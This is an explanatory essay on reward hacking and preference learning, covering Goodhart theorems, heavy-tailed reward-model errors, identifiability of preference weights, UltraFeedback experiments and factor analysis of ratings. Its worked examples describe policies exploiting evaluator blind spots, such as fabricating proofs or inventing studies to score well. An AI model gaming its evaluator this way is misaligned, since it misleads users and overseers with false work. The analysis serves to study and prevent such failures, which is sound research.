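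A second theorem shows when the loss has no limit. Completely optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. The feasible states above each utility level must also form a compact set, which loosely means that going too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if returns diminish towards zero in every attribute, given some further assumptions about how utilities and costs add up.

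The theorem describes the limit of optimisation, so it doesn't indicate how soon the decline begins. How well it fits language models depends on how much improving one dimension worsens another. In an answer of fixed length, every compliment takes up space that could have gone to a warning. But a policy that learns to reason better may improve correctness, clarity and caution together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss in theory. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it includes the attributes people currently value most per unit of resource. Small steps then improve utility, provided the optimiser does not waste resources.

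*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a similar argument to an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort between dimensions of quality, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the designer's real goals. Suppose two dimensions matter equally to the designer, only one affects the evaluation, and the system weights the evaluation and the real goals equally. If quality in each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension, instead of half.

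Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but they compare the result with the best possible division of effort, not with the starting policy, so the ignored dimension could still improve during training. They also acknowledge that effort spent on correlated dimensions can benefit the ignored one, which reduces the distortion.

Wang and Huang's more practical proposal is to predict which dimensions will get too much effort from the ratio of each dimension's weight in the reward model to its real weight. For A, the ratio is 0.2 for correctness and 1.6 for length, so length is the dimension more likely to get too much effort. With a fixed budget, the ratio above which this happens also depends on the other dimensions, so the ranking of the ratios is more reliable than their exact values. Wang and Huang ran no experiments to test the predictions.

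### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise is harmless only if extreme errors are rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the probability that an answer from the starting policy scores above x is 1/x³. About one answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. By producing ever rarer and more extreme answers, a policy can reach any average score with an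 arbitrarily small divergence. If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed too, its average barely changes when the divergence is this small.

The same strategy would require far too much KL divergence if scores were normally distributed. Producing answers 1,000 standard deviations above average 1% of the time would take about 5,000 nats.

The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. But it only shows that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normal errors only slightly weaken the link between measure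 and goal, while power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's make the two negatively correlated among the highest scores.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for text from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search could not cover all possible sequences, but it found no extreme scores that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence.

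If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, over-optimisation would not occur, yet Gao and colleagues clearly observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. In their example, the true reward V is a standard normal variable. The error averages zero at every value of V, but it occurs only in mediocre answers, with V between −1 and 1, where its standard deviation is 2.

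In this example, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average V of about 0.88, but answers that score 4 average only 0.29, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers that the proxy happened to overrate. At still higher scores, average V rises slowly towards 1 but never exceeds it (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0). Errors can therefore be light-tailed and average zero at every quality level, and still cause over-optimisation.

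Reward model A in the two-dimension example has dependent errors too. It overrates very long answers most, and their length also makes them bad. I find this kind of dependence a more convincing explanation of the published curves than heavy tails, because the tests found little evidence of heavy tails.

### Does optimisation push policies into blind spots?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers a broader explanation, the *proxy compression hypothesis*. Human goals depend on many features of an answer, and an evaluator compresses them into a simple signal, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. According to the survey, optimisation pushes policies into these blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. Policies and evaluators also adapt to each other, which can preserve the blind spots.

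The tilting formula supports only part of this. If two answers have the same score, optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. An evaluator that can't distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one therefore doesn't shift the ideal policy from one towards the other.

The blind spot can still do great harm, depending on the starting policy. Suppose that, when asked for a difficult proof, the policy admits 90% of the time that it has none, fabricates one 9% of the time and gives a valid one 1% of the time. The evaluator gives both kinds of proof 1 point and the admission 0. At t = 10, the policy fabricates a proof 90% of the time and gives a valid one 10% of the time. Fabricated proofs still outnumber valid ones nine to one, but the policy now usually fabricates a proof where it used to admit that it had none. If valid proofs had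 outnumbered fabricated ones nine to one at the start, the same evaluator would have produced a policy that was right 90% of the time.

The survey's claim therefore depends on bad answers being "cheaper", meaning that the policy can already produce them more easily than good ones. When that is true in a blind spot, optimisation favours the bad answers. Real training only approximates the ideal formula, and it learns from a limited number of samples. If those samples include fabricated proofs but no valid ones, the updates will reinforce only fabrication.

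Compressing quality into a single score doesn't by itself imply reward hacking. The true reward in the two-dimension example is a single number that depends on both correctness and length in the right way, contrary to Wang and Huang's argument that a single score covers only one dimension of quality. Wahi (2026) similarly argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one score can preserve the full ranking a task needs. Reward hacking depends on which answers the evaluator overrates and whether optimisation can make them common.

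Wahi shows this with an example of five possible outputs, whose average true reward at the start is 0.31. When the evaluator overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true reward under best-of-n sampling first rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows and the worse of the two is selected more often. When the evaluator instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start, so the decline doesn't depend on finding unusual outputs.

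Distance from the starting policy is therefore an unreliable measure of risk. In another of Wahi's examples, the evaluator overestimates the reward of a policy just 0.013 nats away by 0.4, but overestimates the reward of one 0.28 nats away by only 0.15, because the second policy has moved away from the overrated output. A KL limit restricts how much the overestimate can grow, but the general guarantee is weak. When the true and estimated rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the overestimate can grow by at most 2 × √(KL/2). This bound rules nothing out from 2 nats onwards, and choosing the best of about 19 answers already reaches 2 nats.

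## When preference data can separate two dimensions

A reward model can give preference dimensions the wrong weights because its training went badly or because the comparisons never contained the information needed to set them. If two dimensions always change together, annotators' choices can't show which one mattered.

### Complete answers that are never concise

Complete answers tend to need more words. Suppose that every pair in a dataset sets a complete, long answer against an incomplete, concise one, and that annotators choose the complete answer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 88% corresponds to a lead of 2 points. If the reward model adds c points for completeness and s points for conciseness, the data require only that

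c − s = 2.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. They fit the existing comparisons equally well but give different rewards to answers that are both complete and concise.

| c | s | Predicted share preferring complete and concise to complete and long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |

The answers in each pair differ on both dimensions, so both are measurable here, but the annotators' choices can't separate them. The weights therefore depend on the training procedure. If both start at zero, every pair pushes them by equal amounts in opposite directions, so simple gradient descent ends at the weights in the last row. The reward model then penalises conciseness as heavily as it rewards completeness, even though annotators may not dislike short answers.

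Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies the idea to rewards, but requires only that an infinite, exhaustive dataset be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. The undetermined weight on conciseness is therefore harmless for ranking more answers of the two familiar kinds, but not for training a policy that can write other kinds.

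Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that optimising a reward that depended on the wrong features generally took the policy away from the reward's training data, to behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true reward.

### Every combination has to occur

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference data like the results of a medical trial. The prompt and its two answers are the treatment, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. They want to know what the annotator would have chosen if some property of an answer had been different. No dataset contains every possible text, so they assume that a smaller set of underlying, or *latent*, features determines the reward. Observed choices can then answer the question under four conditions:

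- The recorded label is the choice the annotator would make when shown that pair.
- No unrecorded factor influences both what annotators see and what they prefer. Such a factor is a *confounder*.
- The latent features include everything in the text that affects the reward.
- Every combination of latent features has some chance of occurring. This is *latent overlap*.

One of the paper's examples of poor overlap is that complete answers are rarely concise. Another is that replies on professional topics seldom have an informal tone.

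Full overlap is hard to achieve because even ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of answer and over a million ordered pairs of kinds, before counting differences between prompts. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, comparisons between long and short *incomplete* answers would determine s, and therefore c, even if the data contained no answers that were both complete and concise.

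This shortcut assumes that conciseness is worth the same in both kinds of answer. If people like brevity only when the answer is complete, developers need data on the missing combination. The value of a feature can also depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal length differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, so developers may learn little from a dataset of summaries about how long a story should be.

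In real data, two dimensions usually overlap only partly. *Language Model Council* (2024) recorded the reasons language models gave when judging replies in an emotional intelligence test. "More comprehensive" had a correlation of −0.20 with "more succinct" and −0.28 with "less verbose". These weak correlations suggest that comprehensiveness and brevity are in tension but not mutually exclusive.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback

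*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset designed to prevent misleading correlations. It contains four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The pool includes stronger and weaker models from the same family, so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 scored every answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

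Even so, the scores for truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Some of this could be a *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression influences every rating, but a capable model may also be better at both. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that raw correlations between ratings are not enough to show a halo effect. Its language-model judges had raw halo values between 0.48 and 0.79, but averaged only 0.26 on a residual measure.

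Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these scores to test what correlation does to a reward model. They replaced the preference labels with an exact rule:

reward = 1/4 × truthfulness + 3/4 × instruction-following.

The answer with the higher reward was labelled as preferred, and ties were broken at random. Each of the four training sets had 15,000 pairs. The sets differed in the correlation between the two answers' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. The reward model, a small network on top of fixed Llama-3-8B features, was trained on the texts and the labels but not the scores.

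Each reward model was then tested on two sets of pairs. One set contained new pairs with the same correlation as the model's training set. The other contained only conflicting pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, and had a correlation of −0.8.

| Training correlation | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
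| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the training correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered performance by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on conflicting ones. The conflicting pairs were harder even without training correlation, probably because an advantage on one dimension partly cancels a disadvantage on the other, leaving the two responses with similar rewards. The drop within the last column is therefore a better measure of the harm from training correlation than the gap between the columns.

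The test on similar pairs misses most of the damage because it contains few conflicts. If the differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two dimensions favour different answers in 50% of pairs at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. In all the other pairs, one answer is better on both dimensions, so any two positive weights give the right winner. A reward model that measured truthfulness perfectly but ignored instruction-following, which carries three-quarters of the weight in the rule, would agree with the rule on 60% of pairs at a correlation of 0 and 89% at 0.9. A developer who tested this model on held-out pairs from the second dataset would see an excellent score.

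Accuracy doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the weights. Apart from ties, the labels followed an exact rule, yet the best accuracy was only 69.3%, so the reward models must also have failed to detect truthfulness and instruction-following reliably in the text. Correlation between the two dimensions can also make them harder to detect separately, because a network that confuses them rarely gets a label wrong.

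### What a correlation of 0.63 costs

A short calculation shows how much information about the weights is lost at UltraFeedback's own correlation. Let δ₁ be the difference in truthfulness between two answers and δ₂ the difference in instruction-following, both scaled to a variance of 1. Assume that these differences have the same 0.63 correlation as the scores in the whole dataset. Their sum and difference are then uncorrelated, with variances

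(δ₁ + δ₂)/√2: 1 + 0.63 = 1.63

(δ₁ − δ₂)/√2: 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

The sum, which reflects how much better one answer is overall, accounts for 1.63/2 = 81.5% of the variance. The difference, which reflects a trade-off between the two dimensions, accounts for the other 18.5%.

In a linear regression, the standard error of a weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the variance in that direction. The standard error of the weight on the difference is therefore √(1.63/0.37), or about 2.1, times that of the weight on the sum. To estimate both equally precisely, a developer would need 4.4 times as many comparisons for the difference, or 19 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. These figures are approximate because a Bradley-Terry model isn't exactly linear.

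In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a general version of this result for reward models that are linear in fixed features. With high probability, the error of the learned weights in any direction, multiplied by the data's standard deviation in that direction, stays below a bound that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The bound therefore allows large errors in directions where the data barely vary.

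How much a wrong weight matters depends on the answers the policy can write. Suppose the reward model learns the two weights the wrong way round, with 3/4 on truthfulness and 1/4 on instruction-following. It then has the right weight on the sum of the two dimensions but the wrong sign on their difference. Suppose the two dimensions are standard normal among the starting policy's answers, with correlation r. Exponential tilting at strength t then raises each dimension's mean by t times the sum of its own weight and r times the other weight.

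| Correlation in the policy's answers | True gain, right weights | True gain, swapped weights | Change in instruction-following, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.86t | 0.77t | +0.72t |
| 0 | 0.63t | 0.38t | +0.25t |
| −0.63 | 0.39t | −0.02t | −0.22t |

If the policy's answers resemble the dataset, swapping the weights reduces the gain by only 11%, because almost anything that improves truthfulness also improves instruction-following. If the correlation reverses, the proxy reward still rises by 0.39t, but the true reward falls slightly and the policy gets worse at following instructions. Such a reversal is plausible for some prompts, such as a request for five studies that support a false claim, which a policy can often follow only by making something up.

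### When annotators' aims determine the prompts

A confounder can cause a similar problem even if the answers vary enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts and untrained users who write their own prompts. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model that has no information about who is choosing may learn to favour jargon whenever the topic is medical, even when the user is a worried patient.

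For their second experiment in *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged one part of it for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The prompts differ too, since the helpfulness part is mostly ordinary requests and the harmlessness part is mostly attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers noticed that reward models trained on both parts could predict the annotators' aim from the prompt. To break the link between prompt and aim, they had GPT-3.5 label pairs for the other aim.

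With these extra labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no link) to 100% (the original data). They trained a reward model on 30,000 pairs at each level, telling it which aim applied to each pair. They then tested whether the model could apply an aim to the other type of prompt, for example by judging which reply to a provocation was more helpful.

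They compared three designs. The *base* model received the aim as an input alongside the text features. The *multihead* model converted the text into a shared representation without using the aim, then passed it to one of two output networks, one for each aim. The *adversarial* model added a network trained to predict the aim from the shared representation, and training penalised the representation whenever the prediction was correct. This penalty should remove information about the type of prompt while keeping the features that affect preference.

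| Training pairs with matching aim and prompt | Base, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When trained only on matched pairs, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched pairs (chance is 50%), though they still scored between 64% and 68% on matched ones. The more elaborate designs helped only when the training data contained some mismatched pairs. When 80% of the training pairs were matched, the adversarial model beat the base model by 4.6 points, but when all of them were matched, it did slightly worse.

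The labels limit what we can conclude from these numbers. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs by the same aim as the human annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so even a good reward model could not score very high on the mismatched test. The reward models may also have learned GPT-3.5's labelling habits from the mismatched training pairs, which would improve their scores on that test for a reason unrelated to overlap.

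### When more comparisons help

Collecting more data can, in principle, separate two dimensions that are strongly but imperfectly correlated. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the response that is better on one dimension is worse on the other in about one pair in seven, and enough of these pairs will determine the weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe their UltraFeedback result as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability.

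More data of the same kind can't help when the correlation is perfect. A million more comparisons between complete, long answers and incomplete, concise ones would confirm that c − s = 2 without helping to determine c or s alone. More of the same data also can't help when combinations are missing, unless developers can justify an assumption that fills the gap, such as a fixed value for conciseness. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers in which nearly all comparisons provide information about one direction and only one comparison provides information about another. Regardless of the dataset's size, a policy that picks the answer with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average compared with the best policy.

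When annotators have different aims that the data doesn't record, even unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers can be insufficient to determine which answer is better on average. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0, while half the annotators value answer B at 3 and the other half at −1. B is then better on average by 1 point. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, B is worse on average by 1 point. If annotators always choose the answer they value more, exactly half choose B in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone without information about the annotators' circumstances.

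*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the values people assign to answers are normally distributed, pairwise choices can't determine how those values are correlated, but best-of-three choices can. For example, suppose people are evenly split on every pair among answers A, B and C. Their tastes for the three may be unrelated, or A and B may be near-duplicates that appeal to the same people. Pairwise choices are the same in both cases, but if annotators pick the best of all three, C wins a third of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

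### Choosing pairs that separate the dimensions

Developers can separate two dimensions more precisely on a fixed labelling budget by choosing which pairs to label. With 1,000 ordinary pairs at UltraFeedback's correlation, adding another 1,000 reduces the standard error of the weight on the difference by 29%. If the developer instead adds 1,000 pairs with the same total variance, half differing only in truthfulness and half only in instruction-following, the standard error falls by 48%, because each new pair contributes a variance of 1 in the difference direction instead of 0.37. If one response in each new pair is better on one dimension and worse by the same amount on the other, each pair contributes 2, more than five times as much as an ordinary pair, and the standard error falls by 60%.

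Zhu and colleagues derive a similar rule from their bound, that annotators should compare the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects whole batches with D-optimal design, a classical method that maximises the determinant of a matrix recording how much the chosen pairs vary in each direction. In the example with 1,000 ordinary pairs, the two directions have 1,630 and 370 units of variation, and the determinant is their product. Adding 100 units to the first direction would raise the determinant by 6%, but adding them to the second would raise it by 27%, so the method favours pairs in which the two dimensions conflict.

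If suitable pairs don't exist, developers can write them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) upgrades or degrades an existing answer on one attribute that should affect preference, and its theoretical analysis assumes that nothing else changes. That assumption is hard to meet in text. Adding a missing step makes an answer more complete but also longer, unless the editor cuts something of no value elsewhere. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore consider controllable text generation a precondition for collecting this kind of data.

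Annotators can also say why they chose an option. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from comparisons in which an object's size and colour always change together. A reward model can fit all of these comparisons using colour, even if people cared only about size. A short explanation that mentions size shows which feature mattered, even if the data contains no new combinations of size and colour.

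When preference data records only which answer people chose, a reward model's correct choice is weak evidence that it chose for the right reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. The critique was flawed in 20–30% of the cases where the models chose correctly. Training the models to match both human critiques and human choices improved their accuracy on held-out comparisons, but good critiques are expensive and most preference datasets have none.

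Targeted pairs also require developers to know which dimensions to vary. They can start from their own list or use statistical methods to extract candidate factors from their existing preference data.

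## Ways to extract factors from preference data

Factor-level analysis breaks preference data into dimensions, called *factors*, and estimates how each one varies or how it relates to people's choices. A factor may not match a dimension that people would name. Three kinds of method are common, and each starts from different data.

| Method | Input | Output | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
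| Scoring named attributes | Pairs of answers, choices and a list of attributes | A score for each attribute | Which listed attributes go with being chosen |
| Factor analysis | Many ratings of each answer or conversation | Groups of ratings that rise and fall together | Which distinctions raters make |
| Principal component analysis | Embeddings of the two answers in each pair | Directions ranked by variance | How the answers differ most |

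An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

### Scoring attributes named in advance

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, presented PROFILE, a method based on 13 named attributes. A simple program counts words, a trained metric rates fluency and coherence, and GPT-4o assesses most of the others, such as whether a summary has the same intent as its source. For each attribute, PROFILE counts the pairs in which the preferred answer has more of it (C), the pairs in which it has less (D), and the ties (T). The attribute's score is

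(C − D) / (C + D + T).

If the longer answer wins 60 pairs out of 100 and loses 40, length scores 0.2.

Oh and colleagues compared people with eight language models. To see what a model favours when judging, they asked it to choose between existing answers. To see what it favours when writing, they asked it for five answers that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-scoring answers as preferred. These are some of the results for summaries of Reddit posts:

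| Attribute | People | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same intent as the source | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Same formality as the source | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Words not in the source | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.51 |

The summaries had ten attributes, which make 45 pairs. GPT-4o ranked 41 of these pairs in the same order as people did when it judged summaries (rank correlation 0.82), but only 26 when it wrote them (0.16).

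Part of this gap may come from the formula. Oh and colleagues count pairs that tie on an attribute towards T when models write, but drop them when models judge. Suppose two summaries tie on intent in 80 of 100 pairs, and the summary that does better on intent wins 18 of the other 20. Intent then scores 0.8 with ties dropped and 0.16 with ties counted. Summaries rarely tie on length, so length has an advantage in the writing ranking. The result for new words is stronger evidence of a real difference, because the treatment of ties can't change a score's sign. GPT-4o used more new words in summaries written to be better, but favoured summaries with fewer of them when judging.

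A PROFILE score measures association, so an attribute that nobody cares about can still have a high score. Suppose people choose the summary with more facts 70% of the time and ignore length, but the longer summary has more facts in 90% of pairs. The longer summary then wins 66% of the time, and length scores 0.32. In the real data, length, number of facts and coverage of the source were strongly correlated. The human score of 0.26 for length means that people chose the longer summary in about 63% of pairs, but it doesn't show that they liked length itself. A regression on all the attributes together could separate their effects if the attributes differed in direction in enough pairs, for example where the shorter summary had more facts.

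The attribute measurements can also overlap. GPT-4o assessed intent correctly in 43 of the 50 summaries that the researchers checked, but when it misjudged intent or formality, it had usually marked a mismatch because the summary contained a factual error. The intent score may therefore partly reflect accuracy.

Oh and colleagues found that reward models' attribute rankings were closer to people's than those of the policies trained on them. They inferred that the reward models don't cause the policies' mismatch with people. But a ranking doesn't show the size of each weight. One policy, when judging, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people even though its largest score was only 0.11 and it matched their choices in 52% of pairs. A reward model could likewise rank length fifth, as people do, and still give it enough weight for optimisation to exaggerate it.

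### Factor analysis of ratings

PROFILE cannot reveal an attribute that is missing from its list, or show that two listed attributes are really one. Exploratory factor analysis addresses the second problem. It starts from a table with a row for each rated conversation and a column for each rating, and models every rating as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus an error specific to that rating. The weights are called *loadings*, and when the factors are uncorrelated, a loading equals the correlation between the rating and the factor.

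Suppose people rate four qualities. The correlation is 0.8 between accuracy and reasoning, 0.8 between tone and friendliness, and 0.3 between every other pair. The *eigenvalues* of this correlation matrix are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction in the data, on a scale where a single rating has a variance of 1. A common rule is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, which gives two factors here.

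Keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 tends to keep too many, because random data can also produce eigenvalues above 1. With 514 sets of random ratings on 30 unrelated qualities, the largest would be about 1.5. *Parallel analysis* keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) used it to study how language models rate themselves on seven dimensions, and found that the ratings from several models, mostly smaller ones, reduced to a single factor.

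Choosing the number of factors does not determine their directions. The table shows three solutions for the invented ratings. Each cell lists the loadings on the first and second factors.

| Solution | Accuracy and reasoning | Tone and friendliness | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.74, −0.50 | 0 |
| Rotated, factors uncorrelated | 0.88, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.88 | 0 |
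| Rotated, factors may correlate | 0.89, 0 | 0, 0.89 | 0.38 |

All three solutions reproduce the original correlations exactly, apart from rounding. The unrotated solution suggests that people judge overall quality and then the balance between substance and style, while the rotated ones suggest that people judge substance and style separately. More ratings can't settle which description is right, because the solutions would still fit equally well. Researchers usually rotate so that each rating loads heavily on as few factors as possible. This makes the factors easier to name, but it isn't evidence that raters think in those terms.

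### How HUMAINE reduced 30 ratings to four

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used factor analysis to design HUMAINE, a large study in which members of the public compare chatbots. In a pilot study, 514 people in the United States each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip, using a different model for each task. They rated their experience on 30 metrics. Four eigenvalues were above 1, and the researchers tried three-, four- and five-factor solutions with promax, a rotation that lets factors correlate.

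The three- and five-factor models produced *Heywood cases*, in which a rating's estimated communality is above 1. Communality is the share of a rating's variance that the factors explain, which is 0.8 for each rating in the invented example. A value above 1 would require the error to have negative variance, which is impossible. Heywood cases can occur when a model has too many factors or some ratings are unsuitable. The four-factor model was more stable.

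Petrova and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure that researchers specify in advance. Their structure had five factors, including task effectiveness and reasoning, and the estimated correlation between those two was 1.006. A correlation calculated directly from data can't exceed 1, but this estimate can because it corrects for rating error. For example, if two scales correlate at 0.85 and each has a reliability of 0.84, the corrected correlation is 0.85/0.84, or 1.01. An estimate this high means that the ratings gave no basis for separating task effectiveness from reasoning. People might still value the two separately, but in these six tasks the models that seemed to reason well also seemed to be effective.

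The final four metrics were task performance and reasoning; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; communication style; and trust, ethics and safety. Choosing them was partly a judgement call. Petrova and colleagues observed that adaptiveness had also largely merged with effectiveness and reasoning, but kept it in a separate metric to preserve some conceptual detail.

They supported the grouping with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the ratings in a group agree. It ranged from 0.893 to 0.969. For k ratings with an average correlation of r, alpha is approximately

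kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If every pair of the 30 ratings had a correlation of 0.5, any eight ratings would have an alpha of 0.89. A high alpha therefore shows that the ratings in a group agree, but not that they differ from the ratings outside it.

The pilot's factors also describe ratings rather than choices. In the main study, 23,404 people compared pairs of models on the four metrics and chose an overall winner. They declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. The trust ratings had an alpha of 0.925, yet people usually found no difference in trust between models in ordinary conversations. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that such conversations don't bring out the differences.

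### When a halo creates a factor

The halo effect and some participants' habit of rating everything high both make all the ratings rise and fall together. Factor analysis will turn either effect into a general factor, which researchers might then label "quality".

Even when experts grade against written criteria, their scores on different criteria can be correlated. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations from 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria that were meant to be distinct, and suggests that they reflect two or three underlying factors. A single general factor is also plausible, because the correlations average about 0.60, which implies a first eigenvalue of at least roughly 3.4 out of a total of 5.

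Replacing people with language models doesn't necessarily worsen the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences their scores for separate qualities. On one set of essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* measured a residual halo of 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters, and a median of 0.19 for the language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the usual advice to have a judge assess one criterion at a time. A stricter check is to have different people rate different qualities. If accuracy and tone still correlate when nobody has rated both, one rater's overall impression can't be the reason.

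### Principal components of embedding differences

Most preference datasets contain choices but no detailed ratings. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to extract factors from such data without asking annotators for anything more. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models, and build them in four steps:

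1. Run a language model or an existing reward model on both answers in each pair, and save the embeddings.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's embedding.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. The first component is the direction with the most variance, and each later one has the most remaining variance among directions at right angles to the earlier ones.
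4. Use each component as the weights of a separate reward, so that an answer's score is the weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding.

An embedding of 2,048 numbers gives 2,048 rewards, or *heads*. To adapt to a new user, the method measures each head's Bradley-Terry loss L on a few of that user's choices and weights the head in proportion to e^(−L).

The components PCA finds depend little on which answers annotators chose. If annotators had picked the other answer in a pair, its difference vector z would become −z, but the variance calculation uses products of pairs of entries in z, which stay the same when every sign flips. The choices affect the components only if the researcher first subtracts the average difference, as standard PCA does, and this removes the direction in which chosen answers are better on average.

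Suppose every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and annotators always choose the correct one. The correct answer is 3 units longer in half the pairs and 3 units shorter in the other half. Subtracting the rejected answer's values from the chosen answer's gives a difference of +1 in correctness for every pair, and +3 or −3 in length. Once the average is subtracted, the length differences have a variance of 9 and the correctness differences have a variance of 0. PCA therefore puts length first and doesn't recover correctness, the only dimension that determined the choices.

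Luo and colleagues motivate the method with an approximate link between PCA and the Bradley-Terry objective, but the link doesn't favour large components. For small score differences s,

log σ(s) ≈ −log 2 + s/2 − s²/8.

If the differences average zero, the middle term disappears. Among weight vectors of the same length, the objective is then highest in the direction with the *least* variance, so the case for using the largest components has to rest on experiments.

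### What the components predict

Luo and colleagues applied PCA to about 550,000 pairs and tested the first 100 heads. Using embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, one head chose the right answer in 96.4% of pairs about humour, against 69.0% for a conventional reward trained on the same embeddings. Choosing the best of 100 heads after seeing the test results inflates its score, but not by enough to explain this gap, since the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64% on a test of 84 pairs.

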